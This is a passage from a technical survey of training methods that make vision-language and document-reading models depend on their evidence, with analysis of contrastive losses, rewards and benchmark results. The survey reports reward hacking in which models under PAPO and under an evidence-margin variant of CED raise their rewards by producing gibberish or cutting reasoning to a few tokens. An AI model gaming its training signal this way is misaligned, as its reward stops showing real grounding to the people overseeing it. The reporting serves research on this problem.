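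The gains also varied by skill. AMBER scores for recognizing whether an object exists rose in all 12 comparisons, but scores for relations between objects, such as whether a cup is on or under a table, fell in nine. With IC-VCO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, the relation score fell from 75.6% with regenerated pictures to 70.5% with edited ones, below the original model's 74.5%. Deng and colleagues suggest that relation scores may have fallen because only 828 of the 19,453 edits changed a relation. The type of edit does not fully explain the results, however, since more than half the edits changed an attribute such as color, yet attribute scores rose in only five comparisons.

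### Filtering existing pairs

A developer can also select good pairs from existing collections. Wu and colleagues started with two datasets of matched pictures, most of them made by editing or generating images to change an object, an attribute, a count or a position. Some of these changes had failed, so both pictures in the pair showed the same thing.

Their filter compares the images in each pair using two encoders. SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions, and many vision-language models use an encoder of this kind. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and captures more visual detail. The filter keeps a pair if its SigLIP similarity is above 0.7 and its DINOv2 similarity is below 0.5. The high SigLIP score means that a vision-language model may confuse the two images, and the low DINOv2 score suggests that there is a visible difference for the model to learn.

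The filter does not check whether the difference affects the answer, so two pictures of a green banana against different backgrounds could pass both tests. A good local edit could fail the DINOv2 test because most of the picture is unchanged. The filter therefore favors different pairs from Deng and colleagues, who try to change as little of the picture as possible.

The final dataset has 11,149 pairs. About 8,100 of them, drawn from roughly 70,000 such pairs in the sources, change an object, an attribute or a count. The rest change positions. Pairs that swap left and right were not filtered. They are easy to make by mirroring a photograph, although this also reverses any writing in the picture.

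S-VCO's average gain on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B was 8.6% with the processed pairs and 6.8% with the same number of unprocessed pairs. GPT-4o had also rewritten the captions in the processed version as natural questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

### Pictures that provoke a model's own errors

A hard negative for one model may be easy for another. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for pictures that fool the specific model it will train. An object detector finds an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and the program masks it repeatedly until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the masked picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing sink, the picture goes into the training set.

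They argue that random crops often remove the surroundings that trigger this kind of error. Without the rest of the kitchen, the model has less context from which to infer a sink. They also point out that parts of a preferred response often remain true of a cropped or retrieved image.

Their training method uses the masked picture differently from mDPO. They take two descriptions of it that are identical up to a certain sentence, where one continues accurately and the other mentions an object that the detector can't find. Ordinary DPO then compares the two continuations given the masked picture. This is a response pair, so it avoids the false labels of an input pair and the missing normalizing term. But because the loss doesn't use the original picture, a model could lower the loss by mentioning sinks less often in its descriptions of all kitchens.

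Yang and colleagues report that hallucination fell by up to 92% relative to the original models on standard benchmarks. The pipeline covers the same 80 common object types that Object HalBench checks for, so the benefit may be smaller for other objects. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as an error. A masked area in a kitchen may well hide a sink, so mentioning one can be a reasonable guess, though not an accurate description of what is visible.

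*DreamRealm* does the reverse, editing the picture so that the model's wrong answer becomes right. Cui and colleagues sample many answers from Qwen3.5-9B at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, and then add other possible values of the attribute. For the green banana, sampling might produce "yellow", and they might add "brown" and "red" from a list of colors. They rank the wrong answers by average log-likelihood per token and keep the top ones as targets for editing.

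For each target, a second model writes three editing instructions, from the smallest expected change to the largest, and an image generator tries them in that order. In the main check, the second model sees the edited picture and the question but not the intended answer, and it has to reach that answer on its own. This guards against the tendency to see what the instruction asked for even when the picture doesn't show it. People also reviewed the edited pictures and approved 28,960 of them, covering 22 types of question.

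As with other symmetric pairs, a model cannot succeed by always avoiding "yellow". The full method raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11.3 points on MMVP, a test that requires correct answers for both images in each similar-looking pair.

Cui and colleagues also trained three other models on the pictures built from Qwen3.5-9B's errors. The gains were largest for Qwen3.5-9B, which they attribute to the match between the data and the model. But the four models also differ in architecture and starting ability. A stronger test would be to build a dataset from each model's errors and train every model on every dataset.

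### Several altered images at once

A single altered picture tests only one alternative. Li, Wang and colleagues' ranking of the true image above three altered ones is one way to use more. A common loss for this purpose, which *DreamRealm* uses in part of its training, is

loss = −log [ exp(s₀ / τ) / ( exp(s₀ / τ) + exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ) ) ]

Here s₀ is the response's average log-likelihood per token under the true image, s₁ to s_K are the same average under each of the K altered images, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the altered images with the highest values.

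Suppose τ is 1 and the response "It is green" scores −0.2 with the green banana, −1.2 with an edited yellow banana and −5.0 with a street. Their shares of the total inside the logarithm are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.006. The loss pushes each altered image's score down with a strength equal to its share, so it pushes about 45 times as hard on the yellow banana's score as on the street's. Adding more random images would use more computation but teach the model very little.

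The same weighting makes false labels more harmful. If an altered picture still shows a green banana, the response will be likely given that picture too, and the loss will push hardest against this correct match. Cui and colleagues therefore run another blind check on each group of pictures and use the group for these comparisons only if each answer is right for its own picture and wrong for all the others.

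They apply the loss in both directions, comparing all the pictures for each response and all the responses for each picture. This combines the across-image and within-image gaps of a symmetric pair, but the number of scores grows with the square of the group size. An original and three edits need 16 scores, compared with four for a symmetric pair.

### Choices and costs

Deng and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per edit on one graphics processor, or roughly 83 hours for 21,400 attempts. Planning, rewriting and checking each require another call to a vision-language model.

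| Altered image | What it takes to make | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Almost nothing | The model only detects a missing picture |
| Random photograph | Almost nothing | The model only checks the general subject |
| Noise | Almost nothing, or a model to locate the evidence | Visible grain, or evidence that survives |
| Crop | Almost nothing | Chance decides whether the evidence is gone |
| Similar photograph | A search through a large dataset | Many differences, with much of the response still true |
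| Regenerated picture | A caption and an image generator | Changes in style and background |
| Local edit | An image editor, a checking model and ideally human review | Failed edits, editing traces and gaps in the types of edit |

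## Evidence contrasts in reinforcement learning

When GRPO rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess scores as highly as an answer based on the evidence. *Evidence-RL* shows a group in which two responses gave the correct answer, "4", to a question about a car's wheels. One relied on the usual layout of a sedan, with two wheels in front and two behind. The other described the vehicle in the picture, which had one wheel in front, two at the back and a spare.

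### What a text-only reward can't detect

*Evidence-RL* also makes a general argument about rewards that depend only on text, such as the verdict of a language model that reads a response without seeing the picture. Let R be the reward for a response y to a question q, and let G be 1 if the answer came from the evidence and 0 if it came from the prior. Then

MI( R ; G | y, q ) = 0

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reward depends only on the question and the response, so it can't be used to determine where the answer came from. A more capable judge doesn't help, because the text doesn't contain that information.

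The argument applies to responses with the same wording. A judge could tell the two wheel responses apart because one states its assumption about sedans. But a model can write "I can see four wheels" without having used the picture, and no reader could detect this from the text.

The argument applies only partly to correctness rewards, because the reference answer depends on the image. These rewards encourage using the image, but only when the model's prior gives the wrong answer.

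The paper then proves that measuring dependence on the image reduces uncertainty about G. However, the proof assumes that the measurement carries information about grounding, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. Only experiments can show how informative a particular measurement is.

### Comparing success with ordered and shuffled frames

One way to bring the evidence into the reward is to let the model attempt the task under both inputs. *Video-R1* (2025) does this for questions about videos. The model answers the same question from the frames in their true order and from the same frames in random order. In outline, a correct answer earns

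reward = correctness + bonus, if the model does better with ordered frames
reward = correctness, otherwise

Shuffling a video's frames keeps every object visible and removes only the order of events. A model that uses this order to identify whether a person is opening or closing a door should do worse on shuffled frames than on ordered ones, while a model that relies only on the scene should do equally well on both.

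This comparison doesn't require token probabilities, but it does require a second set of responses. It also measures how often the model answers a question correctly, without showing whether any one response relied on frame order, so a lucky guess can receive the bonus if the model generally does better with ordered frames.

*FrameGRPO* (2026) addresses another difficulty for GRPO, which arises with video. If every response in a group uses the same poorly chosen frames, all of them may fail, and equal rewards give the algorithm nothing to learn from. *FrameGRPO* therefore uses several selections of frames within a group.

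### PAPO: maximizing the divergence

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, compared likelihoods instead of success rates. They first examined 200 errors by a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained with GRPO. They traced 67% of the errors to misreading the picture, for example attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle. The reasoning after such a mistake was often sound.

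Their method, PAPO, takes each response the model wrote for the true image e and scores it again with an image e′ in which about 60% of the patches are black. It adds the difference to the training objective:

PAPO objective = GRPO objective + γ · KL( p(· | e) ‖ p(· | e′) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it equals the average input contrast of the responses the model generates when given the true image. Training raises the objective, which includes this divergence weighted by γ.

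PAPO estimates the divergence for a single response as r − log r − 1, where r is p(y | e) / p(y | e′). In the first banana example, the picture raised the probability of "green" from 0.05 to 0.90, so r is 18 and the estimate is 14.1. It lowered the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.04, so r is 0.05 and the estimate is 2.0. Both estimates are positive, although "yellow" has a negative input contrast. The added term therefore rewards any difference in a response's probability between the two images, even when the response is less likely with the true picture. It also applies to every response, right or wrong.

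These are average accuracies across the paper's benchmarks, which mostly cover mathematics, logic and counting:

| Model and baseline | Baseline | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
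| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 |

The reference penalty discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops this penalty and skips groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. The PAPO paper's largest headline gain, a relative 17.5%, comes from the comparison with plain DAPO, where the baseline run broke down late in training. With an entropy penalty to stabilize DAPO, PAPO's lead shrinks from 8.2 points to 0.9.

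The gain over ordinary GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model also comes largely from one test, object counting, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. That rise accounts for about 60% of the total improvement, and the average gain on the other eight tests was 1.3 points. Plain DAPO reached 90.1% on the counting test without any image contrast, so better training in general may produce much of the improvement on that test.

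Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence that PAPO affects perception. In their manual analysis, errors from misreading the picture fell by 30.5%. They also looked at 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the picture. PAPO answered 41% correctly, misread the picture on 24% and made a different kind of mistake on 25%.

### Collapse

The KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose the probability of "green" stays at 0.90 with the picture, but training lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0005 with the masked picture. The input contrast rises from 2.9 to 7.5, although the answer to the real question hasn't changed. PAPO's estimate rises from 14 to about 1,790, because it grows almost in proportion to r, while the input contrast is the logarithm of r.

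PAPO gave the 3-billion-parameter model its best average, 49.9%, with γ at 0.02. At 0.04, the average fell to 34.4%, below the 47.9% from GRPO alone. Without further safeguards, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed even at 0.02. Blacking out the whole picture instead of 60% of it caused earlier collapse.

Collapsed models began their answers sensibly and then drifted into irrelevant words and numbers. The divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in an ordinary GRPO model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to raise the divergence by writing highly unpredictable text.

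They noticed that entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are, rose under both images as the collapse developed. The full PAPO objective therefore subtracts both entropies:

PAPO objective = GRPO objective + γ · KL( p(· | e) ‖ p(· | e′) ) − η₁ · H(e) − η₂ · H(e′)

H(e) and H(e′) are the entropies under the true and masked images, and η₁ and η₂ set the strength of the penalties. They compared this remedy with three others on the 7-billion-parameter model at γ = 0.02:

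| Safeguard | Result | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the masked-image entropy only | Delayed collapse | — |
| Stronger reference penalty | No collapse | 60.4 |
| Penalty on the true-image entropy only | No collapse | 61.1 |
| Penalties on both entropies | No collapse | 61.7 |

The entropy penalties block only one way of increasing the divergence and don't cap it. They also have to be strong enough to work. The model still collapsed late in training when both η values were 0.01, and no entropy penalty prevented the collapse at γ = 0.04.

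However, training can also collapse without a contrast term. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* that plain DAPO without an entropy penalty also ended up producing gibberish, with an average accuracy of 49.0% instead of 55.0%. The PAPO term adds a second source of instability to an algorithm that already needs careful tuning.

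### VPPO: using the divergence as a weight

Huang and colleagues use a similar divergence without maximizing it. Their method, VPPO, blacks out about half the image patches and measures, for each position in a response, how far the distribution for the next token shifts:

dependence of token t = KL( p(next token | e) ‖ p(next token | e′) )

Most tokens hardly depend on the picture. Those that depend on it strongly tend to be numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives, such as "25", "triangle" and "therefore". VPPO updates the model only on the 40% of tokens in each response that depend most on the picture.

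It also multiplies each response's GRPO score, called its advantage, by a weight:

weight = 0.9 + (w − 0.9) · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here, s is the response's average dependence, s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest averages in the batch, and w is an upper limit that varies by batch. A correct response that barely depended on the image therefore still gets at least 90% of the usual reinforcement. Wrong answers have negative advantages, so the method penalizes them most when they depended strongly on the image.

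The divergence only weights the advantages, so the model gains nothing directly by increasing it. But weighting can't create a preference where GRPO has none. If all eight responses to a question are correct, their advantages are all zero and stay zero after weighting, even if half the responses were guesses.

Averages across eight benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show what each part contributed:

| Training | Average accuracy |
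|---|---|
| DAPO | 55.0 |
| Updates on a random 40% of tokens | 54.8 |
| Updates on the 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| Updates on the 40% that depend most on the image | 57.1 |
| Response weights only | 56.3 |
| Full VPPO | 57.5 |

The comparison with random tokens rules out the possibility that training on fewer tokens explains the gain. The paper's headline gain of 19.2 points is over the untrained model. VPPO's gain over DAPO is 2.5 points, and it was 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. VPPO took about 10% longer to train, but giving DAPO the same extra time didn't raise its average.

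The choice of dependence measure affected results more than the method of corrupting the image. Replacing the whole image with gray still gave an average of 56.4%. But when Huang and colleagues scored each token by the drop in its own probability instead of the shift in the whole distribution, the average fell to 50.3%, well below DAPO. They suggest the simpler score misses changes among the other candidate tokens.

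### CPPO: a contrast with a limit

In *CPPO*, Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) returned to training on the contrast directly, but tried to fix two weaknesses of PAPO, whose divergence is unbounded and applies to every token of every response. They argue that increasing the divergence on a misread detail reinforces the misreading.

CPPO first looks for the tokens that depend on perception. It compares the entropy of the model's prediction under the true image with the entropy under a damaged one, e⁻, which has either 80% of its patches masked or 70% of its area cropped away:

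entropy shift = H(e⁻) − H(e)

A large positive shift means the model became less certain when it lost the picture. CPPO keeps the half of the tokens with the largest positive shifts. For these tokens, it uses a third image, e⁺, with a mild change such as a small rotation or a shift in brightness. Let D⁺ be the divergence between the model's predictions for e and e⁺, and D⁻ the divergence between those for e and e⁻. The loss is

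loss = −log [ exp(−D⁺ / τ) / ( exp(−D⁺ / τ) + exp(−D⁻ / τ) ) ]

This loss trains the model to keep its prediction when the image changes in unimportant ways and to change it when the evidence is removed. It equals −log σ( (D⁻ − D⁺) / τ ), where D⁺ and D⁻ measure how far the prediction moves in the first and second cases. The gradient shrinks as the gap between them grows. With the published τ of 0.1, a D⁺ of 0.02 and a D⁻ of 0.50, the loss is already down to 0.008, so training does almost nothing to widen the gap further.

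CPPO applies the loss only to responses with a positive advantage, which normally means correct ones. Rezaei and colleagues tested the parts by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a small geometry dataset:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7 |
| Contrast on all tokens | 35.0 |
| Contrast on the selected tokens | 36.6 |
| Selected tokens, positive advantage only | 38.6 |

Applying the contrast to all tokens and responses had almost no effect. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right tokens and leaving out unsuccessful responses, which supports the paper's criticism of PAPO. The loss needs a small weight even with its limit. Doubling the weight from its best setting reduced the average to 35.2%.

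On the larger dataset that PAPO also used, CPPO averaged 40.0% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.8% and 46.7% for GRPO. PAPO averaged 38.1% and 46.8% in the same evaluation, hardly better than GRPO. These benchmarks don't include the counting test that accounted for much of PAPO's gain in its own paper.

CPPO increased training time by 39%. Training with GRPO for twice as long raised the average on four of the benchmarks from 38.7% to 39.5%, compared with 40.5% for CPPO, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

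The entropy shift can miss the case that matters most for context-ignoring. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.90 and "yellow" 0.04 with the picture, and the reverse when the picture is masked. The model is equally certain either way, so the entropy shift is zero and CPPO leaves the token out. The KL divergence that VPPO uses would be about 2.7, which is very large. CPPO therefore finds words that the model can't guess without the picture, but may miss words where the model's prior is strong and wrong.

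### CED: comparing regions of the picture

PAPO, VPPO and CPPO all damage large parts of the image. A response can depend on the image without depending on the relevant part, for example if the model recognizes a street and guesses that the car has four wheels. Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement (CED), the reward in *Evidence-RL*, tests specific regions instead.

For each training question, CED takes a box around a relevant object from existing annotations. It also picks three other regions of the same size. To neutralize a region, it replaces the image features there with the average of neighboring features, after the image encoder has processed the picture. It then measures how much the answer's log-likelihood drops:

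s(region) = log p(y | e) − log p(y | e with the region neutralized)

This is the input contrast for one region. CED compares the drop for the evidence region with the drops for the other three:

m = tanh( [ s(evidence region) − mean of the other s ] / standard deviation of the other s )

The result, m, lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the evidence region matters more than the others. With C as the score for correctness, the reward is

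reward = C · ½ · [ 1 + tanh( m / 0.2 ) ] + 0.1 · m

In the wheel example, the response that relied on what a sedan usually looks like scored 0.11, and the one that described the picture scored 0.78. GRPO can now reinforce the second response over the first, even if every answer in the group is correct.

The multiplier changes abruptly around m = 0. Suppose neutralizing the other regions lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Increasing the drop for the evidence region from 0.45 to 0.55 then raises the multiplier from 0.16 to 0.84. With three comparison regions, chance could easily cause a difference of that size.

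The reward formula can rank a correct answer below a wrong one if the annotated box misses the evidence, although the paper describes correctness as the dominant part of the reward. For example, a correct answer with C = 1 and m = −0.5 gets a reward of −0.04, while a wrong answer with C = 0 and m = 0.5 gets 0.05.

How often this happens depends on how well the measurement works. Neutralizing the evidence region lowered the answer's likelihood more than neutralizing the other regions did on 63.4% of 500 counting questions and 55.0% of questions about whether an object was present. With blank images, the figures fell to 40.4% and 44.8%, so the signal comes from the picture, though it was wrong on more than a third of the counting questions.

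GRPO can amplify such errors. When all the answers in a group are correct, most of the difference in reward comes from the evidence score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even a small difference into a full-strength training signal. This risk comes with being able to separate guesses from grounded answers where VPPO can't.

### The matched comparison

*Evidence-RL* trained Qwen3.5-9B in four ways on the same 15,314 examples for 2,000 steps. The table adds the paper's scores for the untrained model:

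| Benchmark | Untrained | Correctness only | VPPO | PAPO | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.80 | 89.90 | 86.87 | 86.87 | 93.90 |
| SpatialEval | 52.73 | 40.45 | 38.32 | 8.59 | 54.35 |
| HallusionBench | 47.20 | 57.93 | 58.37 | 58.46 | 78.10 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.44 | 72.90 | 72.97 | 69.96 | 73.10 |
| FREAK | 9.95 | 18.73 | 19.07 | 19.40 | 23.12 |
| MathVista | 80.00 | 73.40 | 72.50 | 14.00 | 83.75 |
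| MMBench | 88.03 | 79.44 | 79.62 | 44.87 | 88.58 |
| MMMU | 66.21 | 36.00 | 37.33 | 33.22 | 75.67 |
| ScienceQA | 90.78 | 82.24 | 81.09 | 34.24 | 93.61 |
| Average | 62.46 | 61.22 | 60.68 | 41.07 | 73.80 |

CED beat the correctness reward on every benchmark, by an average of 12.58 points, and its scores varied little across three random seeds. But training with the correctness reward lowered the model's scores on five benchmarks, and these losses make up about 58% of the total gap. On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, the score fell from 66.21% before training to 36.00% after.

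A model that only failed to learn grounding should have stayed near its starting score. A loss of 30 points suggests that training damaged how the model writes its answers. This may be because the training questions were about everyday photographs and responses were limited to 64 tokens, while MMMU questions often require more reasoning. CED used the same data and avoided the damage, which is an advantage, but it isn't evidence that the model makes better use of images.

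Broken generation is even clearer in the PAPO run. A quarter of its outputs contained repeated segments, and 58% reached the 24,000-token limit. Yet the model did about as well as the correctness-only model on CountBench, HallusionBench and FREAK. Its scores fell sharply on tests such as MathVista, so its low average is a poor measure of its perception.

PAPO also doesn't always fail this way. The model its developers released, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.80% on the same nine benchmarks, up from 61.19% before training. In the VPPO comparison, the retrained version may not match the original method, because *Evidence-RL* describes VPPO's signal as attention weights, whereas Huang and colleagues compute it from output distributions.

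The best evidence for grounding comes from benchmarks on which the correctness reward also helped. CED added 4.39 points on FREAK, which contains images of objects that contradict expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle. It also added 4.00 points on CountBench and 20.17 on HallusionBench, but only 0.20 on VLMsAreBlind, which tests the perception of simple shapes.

The improvement over the untrained model may also be smaller than the table shows. The untrained model's score of 46.44 on VLMsAreBlind is identical to the paper's score for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could be a copying error. All four trained versions scored about 70% or higher, even the one that had broken down.

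CED's average gain over the untrained model was 4.59 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.94 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.33 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest starting scores on most of the perception tests, so the method may have had less to correct.

### Shorter reasoning for a higher reward

*Evidence-RL* also tried a version of CED that scores the reasoning that precedes the answer, using the average evidence margin per token. This seems like a better test of whether the model used the picture, but the model controls how many tokens are in the average.

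Suppose the word "beds" has a margin of 0.9 and ten connecting words have margins of 0.05 each. The average is about 0.13. If the model writes only "beds", the average rises to 0.9 without any change in how it uses the picture.

The model learned this shortcut during training. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version, which scores only the answer. When asked how many beds a picture showed, the model wrote "The beds" and then "2". The standard version described a loft bed with another bed below it before giving the same answer. The version with short reasoning earned a much higher training reward, 0.26 compared with −0.01.

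The shortcut reduced the average gain over the untrained model only slightly, from 11.34 points with the standard version to 10.60. The score was 7 points higher on FREAK and 7 points lower on MMMU, which fits the idea that brief answers are good enough for recognizing a detail but not for problems with several steps. These results also mean that a rising evidence reward can't be taken as a sign of better reasoning.

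Scoring only the final answer removes the incentive to shorten the reasoning, but the reward then no longer depends on whether the reasoning describes what the model used. A model could use the right region and still describe inaccurately how it reached the answer.

### When the picture is blank

Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank placeholder instead of a picture. One asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The untrained model correctly chose 20 tons, but the model trained with CED replied "Cannot determine from image", which was marked wrong.

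*Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behavior because the model did not substitute its prior for visual evidence. That would be right for a question about the color of a particular truck. But here the training made a useful answer worse. A picture isn't needed to know that a cement truck weighs more than 20 pounds, and the input contained no evidence for the model to ignore.

If an answer is correct because of general knowledge, neutralizing the evidence region barely changes its likelihood, so the multiplier treats it like a lucky guess. To avoid this, a developer would have to identify the questions that need no image and leave them out of the contrast.

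The side effect seems limited so far. The CED model still gained 2.83 points on ScienceQA overall, and its average accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by 0.27 points. Wang and colleagues ran a harsher test on PAPO by attaching images of random noise to the text questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter PAPO model scored 50.55%, compared with 50.76% for GRPO, so rewarding sensitivity to images did not make the model noticeably easier to distract with irrelevant images.

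## Training models to follow documents and retrieved text

When a language model answers questions about documents, the evidence is a passage of text that a user supplies or a search system retrieves. A program can remove the whole passage (as context-aware decoding does), cut out the decisive sentence, or replace a fact with a false one. These changes correspond to the blank image, the masked region and the local edit, but text is much easier to edit cleanly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) compared the original and altered passages in NQ-Swap, the dataset of documents with swapped answers, and found that 97.9% of the pairs were identical once the answers were masked, which makes these passages nearly perfect hard negatives.

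A false fact can create a knowledge conflict, meaning that the passage contradicts what the model remembers from training. Suppose an edited passage says that the English footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United States, and the question asks for his citizenship. A model might give these probabilities:

| Input | "United Kingdom" | "United States" |
|---|---|---|
| Edited passage | 0.55 | 0.40 |
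| Edited passage without the decisive sentence | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| No passage | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Original passage | 0.97 | 0.01 |

If the edited passage is the true input, meaning the input as given even if the passage is false, the contrast for "United States" is 2.1 against the passage without the decisive sentence, 3.0 against no passage, and 3.7 against the original. The passage clearly affects the model, but the model still answers from its prior, which is correct in this case.

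### Preferring the passage to memory

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to give the passage's answer in such conflicts. They collected 30,295 facts about well-known people, places and things, which models were likely to remember. GPT-4 wrote true passages containing these facts, and a program swapped in false ones, changing aliases and other word forms to match. The resulting dataset, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions in three equal parts. Questions in the first part need a single fact, which is false in the passage. Questions in the other two need a chain of two to four facts, with one fact swapped in one part and all of them swapped in the other.

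One question asks who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the edited passages, he is American and Željko Komšić is the American head of state. The preferred response follows both changes and ends with "Željko Komšić", while the rejected one uses the real facts and ends with "Charles III". A model could also accept the changed citizenship but rely on memory for the head of state, and so answer "Joe Biden", who was president when Bi and colleagues built the dataset.

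Training uses ordinary DPO on response pairs, with the edited passage as the input for both responses, so the loss contains no input contrast. A model can hardly guess "Željko Komšić" without reading the passage, but it can make "Charles III" less likely just by learning to avoid its memorized answer whenever a passage is present. Adding the original passage, with "Charles III" as the preferred response, would create a symmetric pair and remove this shortcut. The pipeline already produces the original passages, but the loss doesn't use them.

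The shortcut doesn't seem to have done much harm. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, reran Context-DPO and tested it on a version of ConFiQA with true passages. After training, Llama-3-8B's score went from 59.3% to 59.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 68.4% to 78.2%.

On the false passages, Bi and colleagues counted how often each model gave the passage's answer without also giving the real one or rejecting the passage's claim:

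| Model | One fact, before and after (%) | Chain with every fact swapped, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

The paper's headline gains of 35% to 280% are relative. The largest is for Qwen2-7B, which started at only 10.0% on the hardest part. Its average gain across the three parts was still large, at about 45 percentage points.

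Bi and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses barely helped, raising Qwen2-7B from 24.0% to 24.8% on single facts. They conclude that models need the comparison with a rejected response. But Si and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B from 58.2% to 70.3% on ConFiQA with supervised training on their own synthetic data, so Bi and colleagues' supervised baseline may have been weak. Scores also depend heavily on prompts and scoring rules. For example, Si and colleagues measured 69.7% on single facts for Llama-3-8B before this training, almost twice the figure in the table.

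### Removing the evidence or keeping nothing else

*SelfCite* (2025) applies the input contrast to citations. A model makes a statement about a long document and cites some of its sentences, and the method then checks whether the statement depends on them. With C for the whole document, E for the cited sentences and y for the statement, it uses two differences:

drop = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without E)

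hold = log p(y | E) − log p(y | C)

A large drop means that the model needs the cited text to make the statement. A hold near zero means that the cited text is enough without the rest. When the two are added, the term for the whole document cancels:

reward = log p(y | E) − log p(y | C without E)

Suppose a document gives Moore's citizenship in two sentences, and the model's statement of it has a probability of 0.90 given the whole document. If the model cites only one of the sentences, deleting it lowers the probability to 0.88 and keeping it alone gives 0.89, so the reward is 0.01. If the model cites both, deleting them lowers the probability to 0.10 and keeping only them gives 0.90, so the reward is 2.2. But if the model has memorized the fact, deleting both sentences might lower the probability only to 0.85. The reward for the same correct citation is then about 0.06, so well-known facts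 weaken the signal, as they do in CED.

An 8-billion-parameter model can compute this reward for its own citations, and preference optimization then trains it, without human labels, to produce the ones that score higher. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the method raised the combined score for citation precision and recall by up to 5.3 points. The reward compares citations for the same statement, so it trains the model to identify the text it relied on but doesn't directly train it to rely on the document more.

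The Merlin–Arthur game, which researchers at the German company Aleph Alpha adapted from the theory of interactive proofs, changes the correct response along with the input. Arthur is the language model in training. Merlin supplies a passage containing the evidence, while an opponent called Morgana tampers with the passage, for example by cutting the evidence out. Arthur should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. In its simplest form, this corresponds to the loss

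loss = −log p(answer | passage) − log p(abstention | passage without the evidence)

As with SymMPO's pair loss, a model that ignores the evidence cannot get a loss below 2 · log 2. To do better, it has to detect whether the evidence is present, though it could do this superficially, for instance by noticing a break in the text where a sentence was removed.

Arthur must also abstain when the passage lacks the answer, even if it could answer from memory. If the passage never mentions Moore's citizenship, "United Kingdom" counts as a mistake. This rule suits a tool that should answer only from a company's contracts. In a general assistant, it would suppress useful answers, much as CED suppressed the answer about the cement truck's weight.

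### Unfaithful answers from a damaged model

One can also damage the part of the model that retrieves information from the passage, rather than the passage itself. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) switched off retrieval heads, the small components of a language model that copy information from its input. Switching off the 100 strongest in Llama-2-7B lowered its faithfulness score on long answers from 80.1% to 35.6%. Switching off other heads at random had no significant effect.

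The damaged models' errors resemble those of intact models. For example, when a passage gave the area of Lake Kariba as 5,580 square kilometers and its capacity as 185 cubic kilometers, a damaged model wrote "over 5,600" and "approximately 180". Invented content made up 36% of the damaged models' errors and 40% of the intact models'.

The method, RHIO, fine-tunes a model on faithful and unfaithful answers to the same documents. One marker comes before faithful answers and another before unfaithful ones, so the model learns to produce either kind on request. At decoding time, RHIO uses the formula from context-aware decoding with α = 0.2, but it contrasts the two markers instead of the presence and absence of the passage. Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO with the damaged model's answers as the rejected responses. These are average shares of statements that the documents support,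 across five datasets of long answers:

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, faithful answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| Both kinds of answer, with markers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| With markers and contrastive decoding | 82.4 | 83.8 |

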